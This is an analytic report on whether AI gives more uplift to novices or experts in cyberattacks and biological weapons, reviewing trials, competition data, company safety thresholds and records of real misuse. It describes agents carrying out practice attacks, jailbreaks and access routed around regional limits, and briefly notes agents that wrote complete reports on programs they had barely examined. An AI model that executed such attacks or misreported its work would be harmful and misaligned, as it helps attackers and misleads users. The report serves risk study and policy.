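An agent does work that users had to do themselves in the earlier chatbot trial. A person using a chatbot describes the problem, reads the reply, tries the suggestion and reports what happened. They can make a mistake at any step, for example by leaving out an error message the model needed. An agent runs the commands, reads the output and tries something else if a command fails, so the user doesn't have to understand the steps or even see them.

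This leaves few ways for the classroom research to apply, because that research is about what people do with an explanation. If nobody has to read one, it doesn't matter whether the steps overload a beginner or bore an expert.

If an agent solves an exercise for everyone who asks, the difference between two groups' gains depends only on how good people were without AI, not on how well they used it. Every group ends up at 100%, so each group's gain is the share who would have failed without the agent. On the easiest exercise, novices would gain more than technical participants, by exactly the gap between the two groups' success rates without AI. On the harder exercises, where almost everyone failed without AI, both groups would gain nearly 100 points.

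Sperisen and colleagues describe this using the example of "script kiddies", a dismissive name for attackers who rely on programs written by more skilled people. Without such a program, these attackers could not exploit even a known weakness. Claude Code can now write the program and run it on request. Anthropic analyzed people who asked its models for help with attacks and similarly found that working across every stage of an attack no longer distinguished the most technically skilled people from the rest.

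### How much the retest can show

No novices took part in the retest. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts, and they knew that the exercises could be solved and what a solution looked like. They also knew when to intervene if a process was stuck, while a beginner might think it was just slow. That novices could now do the same is an inference, though a fairly safe one for exercises like these. Sperisen and colleagues say that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, but that a chatbot can help with that too.

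The retest used a better model and also let the AI run commands, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Both probably mattered. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 estimate by UK AISI that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have roughly tripled in the eight months between August 2025 and April 2026.

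The reported speed and cost are slightly uncertain because at least one run didn't begin from a fresh system. The researchers saw a model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved it time and money. If RAND included that run in its totals, starting from a fresh system would take somewhat more time and money than reported. RAND treats the incident as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

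A flag also makes delegated work unusually easy to check, because even a user without expertise can see whether the agent has produced the right text. Many security jobs have no such signal. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) warns that people who delegate too much to AI risk invented conclusions, misused tools and wasted time, because such work usually needs judgement about the context and repeated checking. In the follow-up to the reverse-engineering experiment, for instance, agents that had barely examined a program still wrote complete reports on it.

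Longer attacks were also still difficult for these models. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of its ten attempts. A novice whose agent stops halfway has to find out why and suggest another approach, and may be no more able to do that than the novices in RAND's trial.

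RAND's exercises and this network had no defenders. UK AISI says its simulated networks have lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. A real defender might notice an agent that tries many approaches quickly, and defenders can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders, although such tests are much more expensive to build and their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

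### Hack The Box's competition data

Data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells cybersecurity training, seem to show that agents don't make the user's skill irrelevant. If they did, weak and strong teams with agents should perform about equally well. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a three-day competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. It compares 120 teams that used agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

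| Teams compared | Solve rate with agents, relative to human-only | Speed with agents, relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The advantage of having an agent is smallest among the best teams when measured by solve rate, but largest among them when measured by speed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the speed figures as output, reporting that elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as much. In the company's report, the figures compare the median times that successful teams took to solve each challenge. The best teams with agents did not solve four times as many challenges, since the top human-only team solved all 36 and the top team with an agent solved 32.

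The two columns show different patterns partly because a solve rate has a maximum and speed does not. The speed figures also exclude everyone who failed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the weaker teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Using an agent without the skill to direct it may have slowed these teams down. But if agents also let weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, those slow solves would lower the average speed too.

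The company's solve rates depend heavily on whether teams that solved nothing are counted. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% with agents and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. Of the 120 teams with agents, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Counting every team lowers the averages to about 20% with agents and 7% without, a ratio of 2.7.

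The company reached 3.2 by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose 1% of human-only teams and 6% of teams with agents solve a hard challenge, while 60% and 80% solve an easy one. The two ratios are 6 and 1.33, which average 3.7. But the average team with agents solves only 1.4 times as many challenges as the average human-only team.

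The comparison between difficulty levels also depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. On challenges rated "very easy", 42.6% of teams with agents succeeded, compared with 19.1% of teams without them. On "easy" challenges, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio was larger on the easy challenges (3.4 against 2.2), but the percentage-point gain was larger on the very easy ones (about 24 against 14).

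### Why the best teams had agents

A more basic problem is that the company ranked teams by their competition results, which already included any help from an agent. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5%, and the company would count it as elite. The finding that elite teams gain the most speed may partly mean that the teams with the best agents were the fastest. Ranking by results also tends to make solve rates similar among the top teams, because a team has to solve many challenges to get there, with or without AI. If the company took the top 5% of each kind of team separately, its figure for elite teams with agents comes from only six teams.

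Teams also chose whether to use an agent rather than being randomly assigned one, although Hack The Box calls this the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. People who can connect an agent to a competition and supervise it for three days are likely to be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, so some of the advantage in every row of the table would probably have appeared without the agent.

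The company's next competition shows how strong this self-selection can be. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 contest for businesses had an agent account, as did 33 of the top 100. That works out to 68% of the top 25 but only 21% of the next 75. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* concludes that the people who brought help were those who needed it least.

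Hack The Box acknowledges that this association does not prove that agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, which suggests that the people on these teams did most of the work. However, a person could submit a flag from their own account after an agent had done much of the analysis.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the answer. It trains both people and AI agents, and in its report it advises companies to keep their best staff and teach everyone else to work with AI. In its press release, it says the findings show the need for an "AI-fluent workforce". A finding that agents had made human skill unnecessary, or that agents were useless, would be bad for its business. This doesn't mean the figures are false, but the company chose which ratios to put on the cover, and it gives no margins of error.

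The value of expertise depends on how many of the tasks the agent can't solve, which can reconcile RAND's retest with the competition. In the retest, the agent could solve every exercise, so the user's knowledge made no difference. In the competition, in November 2025, the teams with agents failed completely on three of the 36 challenges, and human skill still made the difference on those three. In a contest in June 2025, Anthropic saw Claude solve 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reach fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

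That limit has since moved considerably. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 over the model's 12 runs. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

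## How the trial results compare with the predictions

Only three of the biology and cybersecurity trials gave AI to both a less trained and a more trained group and compared each with a control group. The less trained people gained more in two of them, and the more trained people gained more in the third. None showed that the difference was more than chance.

| Trial | Who had AI | Task | Larger gain, and on which measure |
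|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Biology questions and coding | No comparison |
| Active Site | Novices | Laboratory work | No comparison |
| OpenAI | Students and PhD biologists | Written biology answers | PhD biologists, in points out of 10 |
| Anthropic, virology | PhD biologists | Written procedures | No comparison |
| Anthropic, crop defence | Specialists and other biologists | Planning | Unknown, since nobody worked without AI |
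| Basque and colleagues | Novices and experts | Reverse engineering | Novices, in points per minute |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical participants | Practice cyberattacks | Novices, in completion rate on the easiest exercise and in speed |
| Hack The Box | Teams that chose to use agents | Hacking competition | Top teams gained least in solve rate and most in speed, both as ratios |

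A rough way to combine the three direct comparisons is to divide each gap between the groups' gains by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Estimated from the published summaries, the gap favours novices by about 1.6 standard errors for reverse engineering and 0.9 for RAND's easiest exercise, and favours the biologists by about 1 in OpenAI's trial. With equal weights, novices come out slightly ahead, but chance would produce a lead this large for one group or the other about 40% of the time. Excluding OpenAI's trial, in which the students had a more restricted model, makes the novices' lead larger, and chance would produce a lead of that size for either group about 8% of the time.

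### Verdicts on the six predictions

The evidence weakly supports the prediction that novices gain more when a task depends on knowledge that people can write down. Both cybersecurity trials slightly favour it, and in the reverse-engineering experiment the model was best at recognising published algorithms. The large gains in the trial by Zhang and colleagues are also consistent with it, but the experts in that trial never had AI, so the two groups' gains can't be compared. The strongest evidence comes from customer support, where the most experienced agents gained almost nothing.

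Nobody has tested whether detailed steps slow experts down in biology or cybersecurity, but AI use as a whole can slow experts down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. The developers may have lost time reading long explanations, writing prompts or fixing bad code. The trial compared work with AI to work without it, so it can't separate these causes.

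The prediction that errors reduce novices' gains has moderate support. In Active Site's trial, AI seemed to help with cell culture but not with DNA assembly, where the models' advice was often wrong. But these tasks differ in many other ways, and no trial has varied the model's error rate while keeping the task the same. Novices also seem to check AI output less. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that experts more often steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied it or handed over the work. This finding about habits doesn't show how many errors each group caught.

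The idea that gains are largest at the start of a task has the broadest support. AI helped novices most on the first questions of RAND's exercises, and Active Site's AI users requested materials sooner. In the reverse-engineering experiment, the best performers asked their questions early. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is an exception, because on several sets of tasks the AI group kept improving for hours while the control group barely improved. Perhaps early help matters most when a task is hard to start, and less when people can keep questioning a model about one problem.

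The prediction that AI raises assisted performance more than lasting skill is untested in these fields, because none of the trials took the AI away and tested people again. Experiments in programming mostly support the prediction. Ma and colleagues also found that ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce task completion.

The prediction about tacit knowledge matches the results least well. It correctly implies that AI would help less in the laboratory than on written questions. But AI's largest apparent benefit in the laboratory trial was in cell culture, which people had expected to depend heavily on practised skill. That benefit was borderline, so it is only weak evidence against the prediction.

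The proposed mechanism, a lighter load on working memory, also has little support. Active Site's participants found the work no less taxing with AI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised the share of responses expressing frustration by about 39 percentage points, possibly because the models' text was long and hard to follow.

### How the rival hypothesis did

Models that beat experts on written tests did little to help novices in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues explain this with a version of the rival hypothesis, that experts gain more from AI. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that a reply is incomplete.

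That is plausible, but a trial with only novices can't test it. Previous use of AI might also help people ask better questions, but it made no clear difference to how much they gained in cell culture (P = 0.12).

Comparisons of earlier studies don't settle the matter either. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), which studies data-science programming, describes the evidence as mixed: some researchers found that prior programming experience helped significantly, some found no significant difference, and some found that AI hindered experts. Aguirre and colleagues, however, liken their results to the "skill-levelling" in other studies, where AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. A count of the studies on each side would mostly reflect which kinds of task researchers had chosen.

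Some evidence, mainly from the trial with Kenyan businesses, supports the rival hypothesis on judgement, and the results of OpenAI's trial slightly favour it. Its claim that experts catch more of the model's errors remains untested. There also seems to be no public trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists in the lab, where the ability to act on an answer should matter most.

### What separates the cases

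Which group gains more seems to depend on whether people can write down the knowledge, how often the model is wrong, whether the user can check it, and how much room each group has to improve. A simple formula shows how these fit together:

gain = (1 − p) × c × u − p × (1 − c) × w

Here p is a person's chance of succeeding without AI, and c is the chance that the model's answer is right. u is the chance that the person accepts a right answer and can carry it out, and w is the chance that they follow a wrong one. The term before the minus sign is the chance that AI turns a failure into a success, and the term after it is the chance that AI turns a success into a failure. The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the person would have succeeded alone.

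Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices working alone succeed 10% of the time and experts 60%. Novices follow 80% of wrong answers and experts follow 30%. Experts can use 80% of right answers.

| Situation | Novices' gain | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right 90% of the time; novices can use 80% of right answers | 64 points | 27 points |
| Model is right 50% of the time; novices can use 80% of right answers | 32 points | 7 points |
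| Model is right 90% of the time; novices can use 20% of right answers | 15 points | 27 points |

More errors halve the novices' gain, but experts still don't gain more than novices. Novices rarely succeed alone, so a wrong answer seldom makes them fail where they would have succeeded. Experts gain more only when novices can't use the right answers, for example because a written reply doesn't convey the necessary skill.

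Following bad advice does more damage to people who have something to lose. Even the weaker Kenyan businesses had revenue to lose, and they did worse with the assistant than without it. Catching errors also matters much more in a long procedure, where one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, than this single-step formula suggests.

The formula also covers floor and ceiling effects. If the model almost never gives a useful answer, as on the hardest coding task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, c is near zero and neither group can gain much. If experts nearly always succeed alone, p is near 1 and they have almost no room to improve.

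### Why these trials don't test expertise reversal

The trials with control groups compare AI with no AI, so they can't separate the effect of step-by-step explanations from the effect of correct answers. Even if experts did worse with AI, that wouldn't show that the explanations were the cause.

Chen and colleagues came closer by varying the explanation. Written reasons made people rely on the AI more, whether or not they should have, but highlighting parts of the text didn't. However, their tutors started with no advantage over the other participants, so the experiment could hardly have found a reversal. The only hint of one comes from the few knowledgeable participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

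### The missing experiment

A direct test needs four groups: novices given only the answers, novices given the same answers with steps, and two matching groups of experts. Repairing a simulated electrical machine would be a suitable task. It is harmless, but it requires people to work back from symptoms to causes, as they do when troubleshooting an experiment or analysing a program. The experts could be qualified electricians, and the novices could be adults with no electrical training.

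The researchers would prepare the answers in advance instead of letting people chat with a model. The bare version would list only the necessary repairs. The other version would add the check that reveals each fault and the reason for each repair. The machine would differ slightly from the one in the answer, so people would have to adapt the instructions. Otherwise, everyone could copy the list, and the added explanations couldn't improve their results.

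A week later, everyone would repair a machine with new faults, without AI help. In a final task, they would get AI answers again, with the same deliberate mistake in both versions. This would show whether steps help people notice errors, and because the task comes last, it would not affect the earlier results.

A tight time limit could make step-by-step explanations look less useful than they would be in a project lasting weeks. Siyan and colleagues asked four novices from their timed exam to compare the assistant's answers again without time pressure. The novices preferred the personalized answers, which gave more context and explanation, but novices who are short of time may prefer concise ones.

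Giving everyone AI for the main task would also make recruitment easier. Becker and colleagues report that many more developers now refuse to join their study because they don't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to perform as well as people with the older one did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The missing experiment would also give everyone AI, but would vary the explanation instead of the model.

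*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' domain expertise and skill with AI before assigning them to groups, then balancing the groups on both. It also recommends testing the interaction, meaning whether the effect differs between subgroups, instead of testing each subgroup separately. Other traits could matter too, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that researchers don't yet fully understand which user characteristics affect uplift.

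### How many people it would take

The main result would be the interaction effect, d:

d = (novices with steps − novices with bare answers) − (experts with steps − experts with bare answers)

Each term is a success rate. The number of people needed in each of the four cells is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) ÷ d²

where p is now the success rate in a cell. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If about 30% succeed in every cell, each p(1 − p) is 0.21 and the four add up to 0.84. A reasonable target for d is 13 percentage points, the same as the gap between the two groups' gains on RAND's easiest exercise. Then n = 7.84 × 0.84 ÷ 0.0169, or about 390 people per cell and 1,560 in all.

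This calculation assumes equal cells, one pass-or-fail result per person, independent results and no dropouts. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives:

| Assumption | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 390 | 1,560 |
| 20% of novices and 50% of experts succeed | 380 | 1,520 |
| The effect is 6.5 points | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| The significance level is 0.5% | 660 | 2,650 |
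| Each person does four tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between results | 185 | 740 |

The exact success rates barely change the required sample size, but halving the effect quadruples it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter significance level for new claims about AI's effects. Giving each person several tasks is the cheapest way to improve the trial, although the extra practice could affect the later test without AI. If a fifth of participants missed that test, the researchers would need to recruit about 490 people per cell to keep 390.

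An effect of 13 points is about 0.28 standard deviations, far below the classroom average of 0.93. If AI explanations had the full classroom effect, about 36 people per cell would be enough. Planning for an effect that large would be risky because chatbot users often skim, and because replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect.

Even 1,560 people might not be enough to show a true reversal, in which steps help novices but make experts worse. If steps raised novices' success rate by 6.5 points and lowered experts' by 6.5, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point interaction, but only about a 50% chance of confirming that the steps made experts worse. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would need about 780 experts with each version of the answers.

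## What the results mean for threat models

The trials don't yet show whether novices or experts gain more from AI, but AI companies still have to decide whom to guard against. They start from threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. In biology, the companies' safety policies mostly distinguish between helping less skilled people make known weapons and helping experts make new ones.

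### Thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. CB-2, which Anthropic rewrote in May 2026, concerns new weapons and much more capable people.

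| CB-2 | Wording in April 2026 | Wording since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| How much help | The model significantly helps them | The model replaces a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world |
| How much harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

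The new version requires more help from the model but less harm from the weapon. Anthropic's policy page still listed this version as in force in early December.

Anthropic had explained the problem with the old wording in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Read literally, the old threshold already covered that model and many others because they make expert teams more productive in general, which Anthropic said wasn't the risk it had in mind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new wording counts only the replacement of scarce expertise and ignores other routes. He has a point, because a model that made every routine part of a specialist team's work ten times faster, without replacing anyone, might not count. But a company can't use a threshold that most models have already passed to decide when to add protection.

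In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In April, it had struggled to be confident that Mythos Preview met even CB-1, but it applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. No published laboratory trial with novices supports a conclusion as strong as the September judgement, which relies on tests of knowledge, written plans and specialists' opinions.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework draws a similar line. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so its novices resemble Active Site's undergraduates more than the general public. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had separate levels for amateurs and experts in 2024. The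 September 2025 version has a single threshold for these weapons, which a model reaches if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale.

These thresholds also use old baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if it adds little to what people can already get from other chatbots. Active Site gave its control group the internet of 2025, so its trial does not measure quite the same thing as the thresholds.

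The user's skill matters less in the definitions for cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd. OpenAI's thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do by itself, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. That focus seems sensible given RAND's retest with an agent.

### The case for focusing on novices

The simplest argument is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, a country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would probably have none. Even a tiny chance of success per novice could then outweigh a large chance per expert.

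AI might also lead more people to try, since motivation seems to be part of onboarding uplift. Trials are bad at measuring this because researchers recruit and pay the participants, so everyone has already decided to take part.

Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots mainly lower the barriers for non-experts, while specialised tools for designing biological molecules mainly extend what sophisticated groups can do. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse don't need rare skills, which also supports a focus on novices.

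The large number of novices matters only if each has more than a negligible chance of success. A few of Active Site's novices completed its core tasks without AI, but a real project would be harder. People who want to cause mass death may also be less patient or organised than volunteers for a two-month trial.

### The case for focusing on experts

Experts lack fewer of the necessary steps, so they may become capable of causing harm first. If companies wait for novices to succeed in trials, partly trained people could already have been getting dangerous help for some time.

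Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the letters that killed five people in 2001.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) formulate the argument mathematically in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an attacker has to get through a number of independent steps. The chance of passing each one rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's "power", a combination of skill and resources. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack did happen, a powerful actor would still probably be behind it.

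Small chances shrink quickly when multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step and 100 strong actors each have a 50% chance.

| Steps required | Expected successes among weak actors | Expected successes among strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.25 |

The weak actors are the greater danger when an attack takes one or two steps, and the strong ones are when it takes three or more. Sandberg and Nelson likewise conclude from their model that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source of an attack if the number of steps falls. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the paper. Experts remain the main concern if AI only gives advice, because the chain stays long, but the danger shifts towards novices if AI takes over whole steps.

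There are decent replies to the case for experts too. Experts who want to cause mass harm seem to be very rare. Training isn't always enough either. Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Direct comparisons between the two groups lean slightly towards larger gains for novices, although the group that gains more won't necessarily be the first to become dangerous.

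### How small changes reverse the answer

The dispute comes down to numbers that nobody knows. In an invented example, 10,000 novices and 100 experts attempt the same harmful project.

| Group | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 novices, larger gain | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 10,000 novices, smaller gain | 0.01% | 0.05% | 4 |
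| 100 experts | 5% | 10% | 5 |

If AI raises the novices' chance of success to 0.06%, they add as many successes as the experts. At 0.1% the novices add more, and at 0.05% the experts do. A difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point can therefore change which group a government should worry about.

The comparison depends just as much on how many people try and how much damage each success does. If AI raised the novices' chance only to 0.05% but also doubled the number who tried, the novices would add 9 successes again. If each success by an expert did twice as much damage as one by a novice, the experts would add more harm even in the first row.

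In a second invented example, a project has three required steps, and AI raises the chance of passing one of them from 0.2 to 0.8. A novice has a 0.1 chance of passing each of the other two, and an expert has a 0.9 chance.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Added chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 | 4 | 0.006 |
| Expert | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 4 | 0.486 |

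AI makes the novice and the expert each four times as likely to succeed, but it raises the expert's chance of success by 81 times as many percentage points. The total added risk from each group also depends on how many people try. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts tried, AI would add 60 expected successes among the novices and about 49 among the experts.

In its 2025 trial of planning for biological weapons, Anthropic used a warning level of 2.8 times the control group's average score. The control group averaged 25%, so people with AI would have needed to average 70% to reach that level. If the control group had averaged 5%, the same ratio would have meant a score of only 14%, which is much less worrying. The group with Claude Opus 4 fell just short, at about 2.5 times the control average. But Anthropic gives that group's average a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have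 been from about 2 to 3. The company applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without waiting for a clear result.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total risk from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase.

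These estimates are guesses by experts, or by language models playing the part of experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. The guesses still show where people disagree. The nine human experts, who worked on one scenario, differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 and the other quantities have no such limit. Trials mainly measure the chance of success, so even a perfect trial would not resolve the largest disagreements.

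### Why trials cannot measure rare success

Trials are also far too small to measure the chances in the first example. Suppose 75 novices with AI attempt a complete project and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 4%, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.96^75). By the usual 5% threshold, the trial therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 4%, which would mean almost 400 successes among 10,000 novices.

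If none of n people succeed, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 people, none of whom succeeded. At Active Site's cost per participant, that would be roughly $37 million for the AI group alone. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, the difference that reverses the first example, would take about 47,000 people in each group.

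Researchers can't run a real weapons project, so they test harmless parts of one and combine the results, which compounds any errors. If the estimate for each of five steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 32.

Multiplying the success rates for each step also assumes that the steps are independent, but able people tend to succeed at several, as they did in Active Site's trial. Multiplying can therefore underestimate the risk from novices, because it misses the few who are good at every step.

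### What real misuse looks like

Records of actual misuse avoid some of these problems, since they concern people who wanted to do harm. Most of the evidence is about hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model could contribute and how much damage the activity did or might do. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

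The attackers' technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. That seems to support a focus on novices, since unskilled people could apparently be nearly as dangerous as skilled ones.

The correlation may be misleading, though. Claude judged the attackers' skill by their prompts and tool use, and an expert who delegates everything to an agent might look unskilled. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught and knew a lot about. If the company is more likely to investigate accounts that look either skilled or harmful, the link between skill and harm will appear weaker in the sample than it is among attackers in general. The score also measures risk rather than uplift, because nobody knows what these people would have done without AI. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise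 over the year.

Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine per cent used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. That small group had the highest average risk score, 56 compared with 47 for the whole group.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals who had broken into a software supplier stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

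However, several of these attackers were already skilled. Some ran custom software across many machines, and Anthropic calls some of the criminals "advanced". The cases are better evidence that one capable person can now do the work of a team than that a beginner can do the work of an expert. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has a wider view than any one AI company. In November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. The clearest change is therefore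 in the number and speed of attempts, which trials of individual performance mostly don't measure. The report doesn't show how skilled the attackers were.

The biological evidence is thinner and looks quite different. Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, an online platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some were working on a project that could have made a virus more dangerous. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but automatic filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks this researcher got mostly clerical help.

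All five cases involve scientists, but this is weak support for focusing on experts because of how the cases were chosen. Anthropic picked them partly because they were hard to judge, and it says that obvious bad intent is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. A novice who openly asks for a weapon is easy to block and makes an uninteresting case study. The five cases show that trained people want AI help with dangerous research, but they give little indication of how many untrained people have tried to get it.

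### Limits on detailed answers

If novices are the main concern, it makes sense to withhold long, detailed guidance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimates that a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. A filter that sometimes fails could still stop such a person, because they would have to get past it repeatedly. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, tricks that get around the safeguards on almost any question without making the answers worse. It pays up to $45,000 for each new one that outside testers report.

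Anthropic is less confident about a novice who gets a complete plan in one session and then follows it without more help. The trials give some reason to think such a novice would often fail. Many of Active Site's participants kept using a plan that couldn't have worked, and someone without further access to a model would find it even harder to correct a flawed plan.

Shortening the answers would do much less to stop experts. They may need only one fact, and the classroom research suggests they can do without the steps. To stop them, a company has to block whole topics, not just detailed explanations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* points out that sophisticated users can also make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

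Broad blocks mostly affect legitimate scientists. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm.

AI agents make limits on explanation less relevant for novices and experts alike. If an agent carries out the steps itself, withholding the reasons for them won't stop the user, so a company has to restrict what the agent does.

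### Access for vetted users

Vetting users suits a threat model based on novices, because a company can give biologists and security professionals a less restricted model while keeping it from people without credentials. In February 2026, Anthropic's exemptions from its biological filters included up to 10,000 at one large life sciences company, a few hundred elsewhere, and a separate service for US government users with security clearances.

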